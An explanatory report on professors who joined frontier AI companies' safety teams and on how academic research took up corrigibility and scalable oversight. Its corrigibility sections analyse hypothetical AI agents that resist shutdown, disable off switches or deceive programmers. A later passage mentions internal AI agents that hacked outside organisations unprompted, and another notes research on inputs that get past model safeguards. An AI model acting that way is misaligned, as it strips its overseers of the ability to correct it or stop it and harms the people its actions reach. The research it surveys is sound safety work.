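# Machine learning professors in safety posts at frontier AI companies since 2022, and what their moves did to academic alignment research

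## How did alignment problems get from forums into academic papers before 2022?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people checking them. University computer scientists came to it late. Much of the early thinking appeared on blogs and web forums, and a handful of professors then turned parts of it into papers that other academics could check and argue with. Frontier companies, mainly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable AI models. From 2022 on, several established professors, including some of that handful, took safety posts at these companies or seats on their oversight bodies. Whether this hurt university research depends on what they had been doing for it before they left.

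*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a Transformer article on the field's distance from universities, traces the modern field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, about 25 years ago. Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, a community forum about rationality where some alignment researchers publish first, and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, which admits authors once existing members trust them. The Alignment Forum opened in October 2018 and replaced a site that dated from around 2015, according to the *AI Alignment Forum* entry on the Effective Altruism Forum.

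A forum-originated problem is a research problem that someone first described on these sites, or on related blogs and institutes' pages, rather than in a peer-reviewed venue. Such a problem follows the academic route when it becomes university research, as academics restate it, fund work on it, assign students to it, referee papers on it, teach it and criticise it.

Forum writers and academics tended to work on different parts of alignment. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 alignment preprints and grouped them by similarity of text. Theory tended to appear on the forum and applied work on the preprint server. In the cluster they labelled "alignment foundations", the most prolific writers were Stuart Armstrong (154 items), Scott Garrabrant (95) and Abram Demski (94), none of them a professor. In "agent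 alignment", which covers systems that act and learn from reward, the top four were Sergey Levine, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, all professors at the University of California, Berkeley. Armstrong came fifth. The labels were the researchers' guesses at what each cluster had in common.

### Why a forum post rarely counted

Forum posts had no referees. They sometimes drew very good comments, but nobody was obliged to check the details. One participant in the discussion under *Review AI Alignment posts* doubted that a forum-run review would fix this, because typical commenters did not know enough machine learning to judge the details of a machine learning paper. The same participant said that when academic referees ask whether a problem matters, they mostly confirm that academia already thinks it does. A new problem from a website would therefore almost always fail that test.

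There were usually no experiments, because the worries concerned machines that nobody had built. The vocabulary was also strange. MIRI, for example, called its subject "Friendly AI research". David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe".

The forum writers did not try especially hard to reach academia. Krueger asked non-academic safety researchers why they stayed out of machine learning venues, and the usual answers were that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to write them. The Alignment Forum also worked well enough for them. *Unintentional AI safety research* reports that about half the researchers in a 2022 survey called it their primary outlet.

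A professor who took an interest in one of these problems could supply six things:

1. A restatement of the problem as an experiment somebody can run or a theorem somebody can prove, in terms the rest of the field already uses.
2. Students, who can spend years on it and take it with them to their next jobs.
3. Grants, including public money that a blogger could hardly apply for.
4. Entry to refereed venues, which takes a knowledge of what referees will accept.
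5. Courses, which reach people who have never opened a forum.
6. Criticism from outside the companies, by someone whose salary does not depend on the product.

This report judges the effects of the later moves against these six. Some oversight methods got similar treatment, such as debate (two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less informed judge) and sandwiching (non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts check the result). Corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, is an older case whose full history is on record.

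### Corrigibility as its inventors posed it

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI whose motives are uncertain, guarded by a person who can detonate explosives to destroy it. This precaution achieves little, because a clever system will go after the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed adjusting the system's goals so that it did not care whether the explosives went off. One reader objected online that an agent indifferent to its own death would behave bizarrely, and could, for example, buy a lottery ticket and kill itself if it lost, because it would count only the future in which it had won.

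The name "corrigibility" came later, from Robert Miles, in a Facebook comment in May 2014. That October, MIRI announced a report on the subject in *New paper* (2014), and the report appeared in January 2015 at a workshop of the AAAI conference, a large academic meeting on AI. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Armstrong, set four requirements for a corrigible system. It must tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it builds new systems or rewrites itself.

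"Corrigibility" then reduces the problem to a toy version with one button. The agent takes an action, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one goal function for normal operation, which may be flawed, and another that rewards shutting down. The problem is whether the two can be combined so that the agent shuts down when told to, neither blocks the button nor causes it to be pressed, builds only successors that also obey it, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

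Simple ways of combining a reward for the agent's normal task with a reward for shutdown fail. If the reward for shutdown is too low, the agent will give up other gains to keep people away from the button, and if it is too high, the agent will give up other gains to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. A version of Armstrong's indifference fixes this by adding a correction, so that the agent expects exactly the same value whether or not anyone presses the button. But the agent then won't give up even a trivial gain to make sure that the machines it builds can be shut down.

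The lottery ticket example also reappears, this time with numbers. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. Building an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails raises that to 10, because the agent values being switched off at whatever it expects to get when the button isn't pressed, and the button now goes unpressed only on heads.

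Soares and colleagues did not solve the problem and called it wide open. They also considered an obvious alternative, making the agent uncertain about its own goals, but thought it unlikely to lead to a general answer. Their example was an agent tasked with maximising people's internal satisfaction. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants please people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them.

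The paper was already more than a blog post. It had definitions and theorems, one of its four authors worked at Oxford, and a workshop had accepted it. But it had no positive result and little connection to the methods other AI researchers used. MIRI's research proposal *Corrigibility in AI systems* blamed the field's existing tools, which it described as "not up to the task".

### The off-switch game

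A group at Berkeley thought existing tools would be enough. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) took up uncertainty about goals, an idea the MIRI group had dismissed, and modeled it in a two-player game. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a graduate student, wrote the paper with Dragan, Abbeel and Russell. Dragan later took a safety post at Google DeepMind.

The game has a robot and a human. The robot wants whatever is good for the human but does not know exactly what that is. It has some action in mind, whose value to the human is U, and it holds only a probability distribution over U. It has three choices:

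- Act at once, bypassing the human. The result is worth U.
- Switch itself off. The result is worth 0.
- Defer, meaning that it proposes the action and waits. If the human allows it, the result is worth U, and if the human switches the robot off, 0.

A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise. So deferring yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which gives an expected payoff of E[max(U, 0)].

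Without asking, the best the robot can do is to choose between acting, worth E[U], and switching off, worth 0. That gives max(E[U], 0). Now max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, whatever U turns out to be, so its average cannot be less than either alternative:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring to the human is never worse for the robot than not deferring, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this to a standard theorem in decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value. Here, the information about U comes from the human's choice of whether to switch the robot off.

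Suppose the robot's action has utility U, which is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching off has a value of 0. Deferring to the human has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, since the human stops the bad cases. The robot leaves its off switch alone because deferring has the highest expected value, so nobody has to program it to obey.

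All this depends on the human being right. Suppose the human misjudges 40% of good actions and 40% of bad ones. A good action now goes ahead with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.4, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 20 = 4.8 − 1.6 = 3.2. Acting without asking is still worth 4, so the robot does that. With these payoffs, deferring is better only if the human's error rate is below one in three.

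Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observed that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. They modelled a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and showed that the robot's incentive to defer to the human grows with its own uncertainty and shrinks as the human gets less reliable. Designers cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from.

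### What the restatement gained

The best result in the 2015 model was an agent that was indifferent to its off switch. In the game, the robot has a positive incentive to keep the switch, and anyone can change an assumption and recalculate the size of that incentive. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, working in Sweden and Australia, did so within a year in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017). They allowed any belief about U and any pattern of human error, and showed that five quantities determine what the robot does. The 40% calculation above is a special case of their analysis.

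The acknowledgements in *The Off-Switch Game* list a National Science Foundation (NSF) fellowship for Hadfield-Menell, an NSF career award, and money from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy and from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley centre that Russell founded in 2016. The paper passed peer review for the main track of IJCAI 2017, one of the oldest AI conferences. Nalisnick later taught the game alongside the 2015 paper in *The Off-Switch Problem*, a lecture at the University of Amsterdam. The paper's ties were not only academic, since Abbeel's affiliations on it already included OpenAI.

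### What it left out

Soares and colleagues had asked how to correct a machine whose makers gave it the wrong goals. The robot in the game instead has the right goal, the human's good, but doesn't know exactly what that good consists of. The robot makes only one decision. It builds no successors, so the hardest of the 2015 requirements doesn't arise.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) addressed this gap directly, with funding from MIRI and a framework adapted from the Berkeley group's. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory of robots that learn a human's goals, and the game is part of it. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a sign error into the robot's model of human values, so that the −50 looks like +54. A robot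 with the error takes the risky action whatever the human says. The error and the bad outcome occur together 5% of the time, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever strategy the human uses.

Adding an off switch that the robot may choose to ignore does not help. Hard-wiring the robot to obey the switch raises the human's average to 0.9, but only until the robot finds a way to avoid the situations in which the switch works. People want an off switch for when everything else has gone wrong, but the theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about human values are still sound. Carey seems right that such theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

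MIRI's side also raised the "problem of fully updated deference". Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blogger's attempt to make sense of the dispute, simplified the problem to an AI that is sure humans want the universe full of paperclips and unsure only of the colour. The AI defers while it has something to learn. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer, and if it foresees this, it may prefer not to be switched off in the meantime.

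Hadfield-Menell and colleagues partly concede the point in the Berkeley paper. In their game, a robot that is certain of U defers only to a perfectly rational human, and they list as a limitation that the switch is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Its deference fades as it learns, but the need for deference fades too only if the robot's starting beliefs include the truth about human preferences. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can write down good enough starting beliefs, which the game doesn't address.

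In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Neth (2025) used decision theory to challenge the theorem. An agent may rationally refuse free information if it gives extra weight to worst cases or is not certain it will update its beliefs correctly. The robot may also mishear the answer. In one of Neth's examples, an assistant is 90% sure that its user wants a hotel booking, with a value spread evenly between −10 and 90. Booking outright has an expected value of 40, compared with 40.5 for asking first. If slightly more than 1% of answers are garbled, asking becomes the worse choice. The paper was refereed at *Philosophical Studies*, and its acknowledgements thank the audience at a workshop of Russell's own centre. The field meets the sixth item on the list, since the centre where the theorem originated gave a hearing to one of its critics.

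Garber and colleagues later changed the game so that the human and the robot each see only part of the situation. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), they found that private information can lead even a robot with the right goals to resist shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves corrigibility for an adapted version of the game, using ranked goals instead of the uncertainty central to the Berkeley group's approach.

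According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), researchers had made little progress since 2015 on goals that are both useful and corrigible. But in January 2026 Nayebi (2026), at Carnegie Mellon University, was still setting out the 2015 paper's five requirements for corrigibility in work for an academic workshop.

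## Which professors moved, into what posts, and for what reasons?

Anca Dragan, who co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game," went on to direct AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. She is one of nine professors who make up the main cases between 2022 and 2026. The term "machine learning professor" fits some of them loosely. Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak are theoretical computer scientists, Sam Bowman holds a joint post in linguistics, data science and computer science, and Jacob Tsimerman is a pure mathematician who had just won the Fields Medal.

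| Professor | University | Company and post | Start | Terms | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson | University of Texas at Austin | OpenAI, research on the theory of alignment | June 2022 | One-year leave, later extended; 30% of time kept for the university | Back in Austin since 2024 |
| Sam Bowman | New York University (NYU) | Anthropic, leads a research group | Summer 2022 | Open-ended research leave | Still on leave |
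| Roger Grosse | University of Toronto | Anthropic, research staff | By 2023 | Holds both posts | Lists both posts |
| Aleksander Madry | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | OpenAI, Head of Preparedness | Late 2023 in that post | On leave from MIT roles | Left OpenAI in May 2026, returned in October |
| David Duvenaud | University of Toronto | Anthropic, led a team on alignment evaluations | By 2024 | Temporary | Back in Toronto |
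| Boaz Barak | Harvard University | OpenAI, research staff | By 2024 | Holds both posts | Lists both posts |
| Anca Dragan | University of California, Berkeley | Google DeepMind, director of AI safety and alignment | By 2024 | Holds both titles | Listed under both titles |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon University | OpenAI, board member and safety committee chair | August 2024 | Board seat alongside a full university job | Still chair in September 2026 |
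| Jacob Tsimerman | University of Toronto | OpenAI, AI safety | Announced July 2026 | Leaving the university | Said he would move within weeks |

"By 2023" and "by 2024" mean that the person was working at the company in that year and may have started earlier. Grosse and Barak, for example, list both of their jobs on their personal web pages without start dates.

### Who was in charge of anything

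Job titles are a poor guide to what these professors do. Bowman and Grosse are both members of technical staff at Anthropic, and Barak has the same title at OpenAI. The title sounds junior, but Bowman says he spends most of his time leading a research group. Grosse works in Anthropic's Alignment Science team on training data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to the examples that caused it. Barak works on alignment and safety. Neither Grosse nor Barak mentions leading a team.

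The research nonprofit FAR.AI's page *Anca Dragan* lists her as Director of AI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind and as an associate professor at Berkeley. Duvenaud ran a team at Anthropic before he went back to Toronto. Aaronson went to OpenAI to work on theory. Tsimerman announced that he would work on safety there too, but did not name any group he would run.

Whether a professor leads a team or joins one as a staff researcher matters because a leader has some say in which problems other people work on, while even an eminent staff researcher mostly has a say only in their own. If a professor who used to bring problems from forums into the university now picks problems for thirty people at a company, that is a larger change than if they had joined somebody else's group.

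Kolter took a board seat at OpenAI rather than a staff job. OpenAI (2024) announced on 8 August that he would join the board and its Safety and Security Committee, and described him as a professor and the head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, where he had worked for 12 years. By the following autumn he was chairing the committee, which Fortune (2025) described as a four-person panel with the authority to halt the release of a new system. He was still its chair when OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a former employee and a pioneer of alignment research, to the board, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

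In late 2023 OpenAI announced that Madry would lead Preparedness, a new team that would test the company's models for catastrophic risks. These included persuasion aimed at individuals, cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and "autonomous replication and adaptation", which roughly means a system that copies itself and keeps going without human help. The team would also write a policy tying the company's decisions to the risks it found. On 6 December 2023, Madry submitted a statement as Head of Preparedness to a Senate forum on AI.

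In July 2024 OpenAI moved Madry out of that job, and the accounts of why differ in tone. Reuters (2024) quoted the chief executive, Sam Altman, who said Madry was working on a "very important research project" and that two other executives would take over Preparedness in the meantime. A spokesperson said he would have a bigger role in research. A CNBC report, NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, said the company had "removed" him from his role and given him a job focused on AI reasoning, and that he was on leave from his roles at MIT.

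These accounts are compatible. Madry's bigger research job may well have been a promotion, but he had come to run a safety team and was now working on making models reason better. Most people would call that capability research, whatever use it later has for safety. He had led Preparedness for well under a year.

He then left OpenAI altogether, planning a new venture on the economic implications of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, a summary of a report in The Verge. *Prioridad central* (2026), in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, dates his resignation to May and announces his return on 23 October to work alongside OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Less than three weeks later, a Polish interview, WP Tech's *Prof. Mądry nie ma złudzeń* (2026), described him as an OpenAI researcher working on the safety of models. So he did return, and to safety work, which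 he had apparently left two years before he left the company.

### Leave, split time and resignation

Aaronson published the fullest account of his terms. In his June 2022 blog post *OpenAI!*, he said he would start the following week and stay for a year. He would work mostly from home in Texas, for family reasons, and occasionally travel to San Francisco. He would keep 30% of his time for his students and postdocs and for the university's Quantum Information Center, which he ran. After the year, he planned to return to full-time teaching and to "quantum stuff", his main intellectual love. He had signed a non-disclosure agreement but promised to keep blogging his general thoughts about AI safety.

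In the comments, a student asked whether he would still teach his quantum information course that year. He replied that he would not, and that the students who had been counting on it gave him more pause than anything else. He stayed two years instead of one and returned to Austin in 2024.

Bowman's leave started at almost the same time and had not ended by December 2026, more than four years later. His NYU page gives the dates as "Summer 2022–?" in one place and 2022 "through at least 2025" in another. He kept advising research at NYU but took no new students. His newer personal page calls the leave "long-term" and says he is "officially" an associate professor. He organised an alignment group at NYU during the first part of the leave, and he now describes his leadership of it in the past tense.

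Bowman was doing very well by ordinary academic standards. According to the same NYU page, he had won tenure and new funding from the National Science Foundation's CAREER programme, Google and Open Philanthropy. His group had also just built two large reading-comprehension benchmarks with specialist writers. This record makes it hard to argue that the university had let him down. Tenure also makes leaving less risky, since a tenured professor on leave has a job to come back to, while an assistant professor who spends four years at a company probably does not.

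It is harder to say what Grosse, Barak and Dragan did, because their joint company and university titles don't show how they divide their time. Besides his associate professorship, Grosse holds a chair in technology and society at Toronto, a Canada CIFAR AI Chair and a senior fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, so funders outside the companies were still backing his university work. Barak has a named chair at Harvard.

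Second jobs had been common among computer science professors for years. Kolter had been chief data scientist at the software company C3.ai, and when he joined OpenAI's board he was also chief expert at Bosch and chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI security startup. After 2022, professors began taking second jobs at companies that trained frontier models and wanted them for safety roles.

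Tsimerman is the one professor who, according to press reports, did not ask for leave. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that he is leaving the University of Toronto, where he began studying mathematics at 16 and returned to teach after Princeton and Harvard. He announced the move at a press conference after winning the Fields Medal for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, a statement in geometry with consequences for number theory.

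Two of the nine, Aaronson and Duvenaud, left their universities and came back. Kolter never left, and Bowman has not returned. Madry's leave from MIT led to a second spell at OpenAI, and no return has been reported. The question of return doesn't apply to the three who hold double titles, and it is too early to ask it of Tsimerman.

### What they said about why

Aaronson came to alignment through his blog, where several commenters asked what it would take to get him to work on it. He treated the question as an amusing hypothetical and answered that money was not the main thing. He would need a technical question, even a small one, that somebody could conceivably answer and on which he had an unusual angle. He said he had a terrible record of working on topics merely because he felt he should. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask if he was serious.

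Aaronson had known of Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings since about 2005 but had set them aside because he thought nobody could say what to do *today* about a future superintelligence. In 2008 he had written a post called "The Singularity Is Far". By 2022 two things had changed his mind. Christiano, who had been his undergraduate student at MIT, and others had started on a mathematical theory of alignment, with debate as one example. The theory was primitive, but Aaronson could see how to build on it. More important to him, systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, finally gave researchers something to test their intuitions on.

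Yudkowsky, who had spent years telling people to drop everything and work on AI alignment, had meanwhile concluded that humanity was almost certainly doomed. Aaronson, a well-known complexity theorist, noticed the irony that Yudkowsky had given up hope at about the time he himself agreed to work on the problem.

Some readers thought Aaronson had waited to work on alignment until it was respectable. He admitted this but defended the choice. He could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded over decades against the opposition of mainstream science, so he argued that the best time to join a fringe subject is when you can see how it will become mainstream. He had done the same with quantum computing as a teenager in the 1990s. He conceded that his argument might be self-serving.

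The choice was probably never that stark. The Berkeley group published "The Off-Switch Game" at a main peer-reviewed AI conference years before GPT-3 was widely known, so professors could work on a fringe problem early if they found respectable mathematics for it. But Aaronson's rule describes how many academics behave, and it helps explain why most of these moves came after 2022 and hardly any before.

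Aaronson also raised the suspicion that OpenAI only wanted to be able to say he was working on the problem. He wrote that he could not prove otherwise and that people would have to judge him by his work. Four years later, Tsimerman's appointment drew a similar reaction from the machine learning professor Luca Ambrogioni, who compared it to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager", according to BetaKit.

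Explaining his move, Tsimerman called AI safety the most important question of our time and said the best place for him to work on it was inside a machine learning lab. He had already co-written a paper in 2025 on "omnicidal" futures, in which AI leads to the deaths of most or all of humanity.

Grosse has twice explained why he works on safety. He wrote the first statement, *Roger Grosse*, when he was an assistant professor. It was for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. He wrote that machines smarter than people seemed likely "in the next few decades" and that the only hope was to prepare well in advance. He intended to focus on safety as much as he could "while maintaining the quality of the research". One topic he planned to study was the emergence of mesa-optimizers, a forum term for trained systems that pursue their own goals,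 which may differ from the goal of the training. On his current page, he no longer mentions decades. He writes that AI is moving so fast that keeping it reliably in line with human values "seems like the most important thing" to work on.

Dragan answered the same institute's question very differently, writing in Future of Life Institute's *Anca Dragan* that she was "highly skeptical" that anyone could extrapolate from current progress to general AI anytime soon. She worried that current methods give designers no good way to build agents that avoid harmful side effects, and that such effects could be catastrophic for society even with capable but narrow tools. The statement is undated, so she may have written it some years before she took her job at DeepMind and changed her mind in between.

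Still, Dragan's argument would justify the job even if she hadn't. If narrow systems can already do catastrophic damage, somebody has to work on alignment at the companies that build them, and it makes little difference whether general AI is five years away or fifty. Unlike Grosse's argument, and presumably Tsimerman's, hers doesn't depend on a forecast.

Several of the others also gave reasons that did not depend only on superintelligence. Aaronson complained that people worried about biased algorithms and people worried about superhuman AI were "at each other's throats", and argued that they were looking at two ends of one continuum. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Madry (2023) told the senators that the company wanted to consider the full range of risks, from near-term to long-term, although his own team dealt with catastrophic risks. Kolter told the Associated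 Press, in the interview that Fortune carried, that "we're not just talking about existential concerns here". This is partly how company officials talk in public, but it is also a position the professors could defend to those of their colleagues who thought the forum writers were cranks.

Bowman and Barak say less about their motives on their own pages. Bowman writes that he works on language model alignment and evaluation. Barak lists safety first among his research interests, ahead of the foundations of machine learning and theoretical computer science, the field in which he co-wrote a standard textbook.

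### What the companies could offer

Access to models is the attraction easiest to connect to actual research. The first question on Grosse's list is which training examples were responsible when an AI system does something surprising. To answer it for a frontier model, a researcher needs access to the model's internals and training data, both of which companies guard. A professor in Toronto can study the question on a small open model and hope the answer carries over, or he can go to Anthropic and study it on a frontier model.

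Universities can do some safety research well, such as testing a model from outside, as long as the company sells access to it. In 2023, Kolter's university team in Pittsburgh worked on automated ways to find inputs that get around a language model's safeguards. That work made him attractive to OpenAI, which praised it when announcing his appointment. Explaining why a model behaves as it does is much harder from outside the company.

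Computing power explains the theorists' moves less well than one might expect. Aaronson told a reader that he would be doing computational complexity theory, as he had for his whole career, and not writing machine learning code. He could have done that work in Austin without a company's computers. Access to those computers must have mattered much more to Grosse and Bowman, who run experiments on large models.

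A story from Madry's Polish interview suggests that by 2026 the two attractions had become hard to separate. An OpenAI model had solved several hundred open problems in theoretical computer science, including one Madry had worked on for years without success. He assumed that the solution had taken many AI agents and enormous computing resources, but it had taken 15 minutes. A university could easily have paid for 15 minutes of computing, but it did not have the model.

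Madry told WP Tech that doing mathematics without AI is now "just a hobby" and that he could not imagine mathematicians competing with the models over the next six months or after. On Tsimerman's move, BetaKit cites the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit, who said that a Fields medallist has no bigger prize in mathematics left to win and that AI has changed things for a competitive person. Tsimerman did not give this as a reason. But a mathematician who believes that machines are about to take over proving theorems has less to give up by leaving than Aaronson had in 2022, when he had quantum computing to return to.

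Concern about AI had also grown by the time of the later moves. In the weeks before Tsimerman's announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that internal AI agents had hacked outside organisations without being instructed to. Tsimerman publicly welcomed an open letter in which employees of frontier companies asked the US government for the means to slow or pause AI development. La Nación reported Madry's return that October in the context of growing concern about the pace of AI. Aaronson, who moved earlier, had set aside one year and kept 30% of it for Austin. Two or three cases are weak evidence of a trend, but the later moves seem more driven by alarm about AI.

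Pay is another possible reason for the moves. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised Madry's old job, Head of Preparedness, at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The job involved developing threat models, testing what the models can do and setting the thresholds at which the company must add safeguards. American universities rarely pay computer science professors anything close to that salary, and they have no equity to give. But the figure is for one senior vacancy at the end of 2025, so it is weak evidence of what Madry earned in 2023 or what Anthropic pays Grosse. Altman's public appeal for applicants focused on the work rather than the pay, inviting people to help work out how defenders could use the models' new abilities while attackers could not, and how anyone could trust systems that improve themselves (Fortune, 2025).

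Aaronson's remark that money was not the main thing is weak evidence on its own, because people rarely say they are moving for the salary. Their actions are somewhat better evidence. Aaronson and Duvenaud went back to university jobs while the companies were growing richer. Madry resigned from OpenAI to start something new, but returned within six months to work on safety. Kolter continued to run his university department. None of this rules out pay as a reason for the others, and a professor on leave can take a company's salary for a few years without giving up the university post.

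## What became of the alignment group Sam Bowman started at New York University?

Bowman has both a university post and a research group to go back to. He founded the NYU Alignment Research Group in 2022, the year his leave began, and writes on his homepage that he led it "during 2022-24". The group continued after that. NYU (2026) announced in July that Microsoft had given the group $25,000, and listed Bowman as one of its three leaders, alongside assistant professors He He and Mengye Ren.

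The group continued, at least formally, after its founder left, but that doesn't settle whether its research did too. Its main subject was scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that the supervisors cannot judge unaided. That work runs from a forum post in 2021 to experiments published in autumn 2026.

### Introducing language researchers to AI risk

Bowman works in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. In 2021 he thought that most active NLP researchers either had never encountered the arguments about AI risk or saw no connection between them and language models. He wrote a position paper, *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021), to introduce them to the subject. The paper approaches it indirectly, beginning with a complaint about citations.

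In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that a simple program could fool the best systems of the day, but not people, by adding text to reading-comprehension questions. Four years later, researchers were still citing this as a fact about neural networks in general. But on the harder of the two test sets, the best system that Jia and Liang studied had scored 39 out of 100, and a system from 2019 had scored 69. Bowman also randomly sampled ten 2021 conference papers that analysed language models, and found that none of them studied a model released after the summer of 2019.

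He called the habit underclaiming and gave two reasons to worry about it. First, if researchers tell a company that its biased hiring software doesn't understand language, but the company can see that the software works well enough for its purposes, it has little reason to listen to them about the bias either. Second, if language systems came close to human performance, the effects could be catastrophic without preparation, and a field that misjudges what its systems can do is badly placed to prepare.

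Bowman posted a draft on the Alignment Forum a month before he planned to submit it. One reader objected that academics criticize older systems mainly to make their own look better, and Bowman agreed that he had been too charitable to some of those academics. He thanked the forum's contributors in the published version.

It was a good introduction because people didn't have to believe anything about superintelligence to agree that they should cite current models. But it didn't pose an alignment problem that a student could solve.

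In 2022 Bowman also used the forum to bring its readers to the university. His posts included a job advertisement for alignment research at NYU, a guide to AI safety and related communities, and a survey of NLP researchers' views. In comments, he wrote that "clumsy, arrogant presentations" of the case for concern about AI increasingly put academics off. He also thought one contest would look "pretty fishy" to established researchers because it had large prizes, subjective criteria and judges from a small circle.

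Bowman conceded that the Inverse Scaling Prize, which he was helping with, raised some of the same concerns. The contest was meant to find tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. He thought its more precise criteria, larger and more varied panel, and outside reviewers at least partly addressed those concerns.

### What the group set out to do

Bowman launched the group with an essay on an NYU website. He argued that another decade or so of progress at the same rate could plausibly bring human-like behaviour in most language use, reasoning and planning. A system that pursued almost any goal hard enough would then, he argued, have reason to prevent its own shutdown and acquire power. He told his colleagues that they could take this seriously without joining any of the "confusing mess of communities" with some claim on the history of AI safety, because the basic premise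 stood regardless.

About a dozen researchers signed on at the start, with some of the funding coming from Open Philanthropy. Bowman did not oversell the institution. University labs, he explained, are mostly labels for clusters of people in existing departments, and this label was a signal that its members would choose their research with the risks in mind. They planned to work on:

- debate and related methods, which use an AI system's own abilities to help people supervise it
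- sandwiching experiments
- generalisation, for example whether a model trained to be truthful on simple questions stays truthful on harder ones
- chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes out before answering, and how far these can diverge from what it actually does
- ways to understand and communicate how hard the problem is, possibly including contests like the Inverse Scaling Prize

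Several of these came directly from the forums. Bowman argued for them on the grounds that alignment had plenty of open problems that "look like NLP research", so people with his training could start at once.

Bowman was already spending time at Anthropic on sabbatical when he wrote the essay. He recommended the company to readers who wanted a job, along with OpenAI, DeepMind, the nonprofit Redwood Research and Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley. He acknowledged that some of these places were plausibly doing some of the most dangerous work in the field, but he thought that if they were hiring people for safety, it was worth making sure those people succeeded.

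### How sandwiching became an experiment

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy proposed sandwiching in a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum. Researchers wanted to know how people could supervise a system more capable than themselves, but they had no such system to practise on. Cotra suggested using tasks on which a model already outperforms ordinary people but falls short of experts.

Medical advice was one example. A large language model has been trained on more medical research than any one doctor has read, but also on a lot of outdated research and social media nonsense. Could people with no medical training get it to give only appropriate advice, without asking a doctor or opening a textbook?

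In a 2022 forum post called "Artificial Sandwiching", Bowman asked when researchers could run such tests without human participants. The experiment he then led used humans after all. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, described the full procedure:

1. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than the non-experts and less capable than the experts.
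2. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model by questioning, prompting or retraining it. They may not use any help from experts, including anything already written.
3. They stop when they are convinced that the model does the task well.
4. The experts review the results and compare them with what the model can do under their own careful supervision.
5. The researchers revise the oversight method and run the cycle again.

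The aim is a method that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to check the work of a model that outperforms every expert.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler version. The participants could only chat with the model, an unpublished Anthropic assistant, and answer keys replaced the experts. Five people answered 100 questions from MMLU, a benchmark drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. Another five answered questions on short stories of about 5,000 words from QuALITY, a reading benchmark that Bowman had helped to build. This second group had five minutes for each question. Every question in both benchmarks had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

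| Who answered | MMLU, % correct | QuALITY, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, using the best of 20 written-out lines of reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, answers combined by weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

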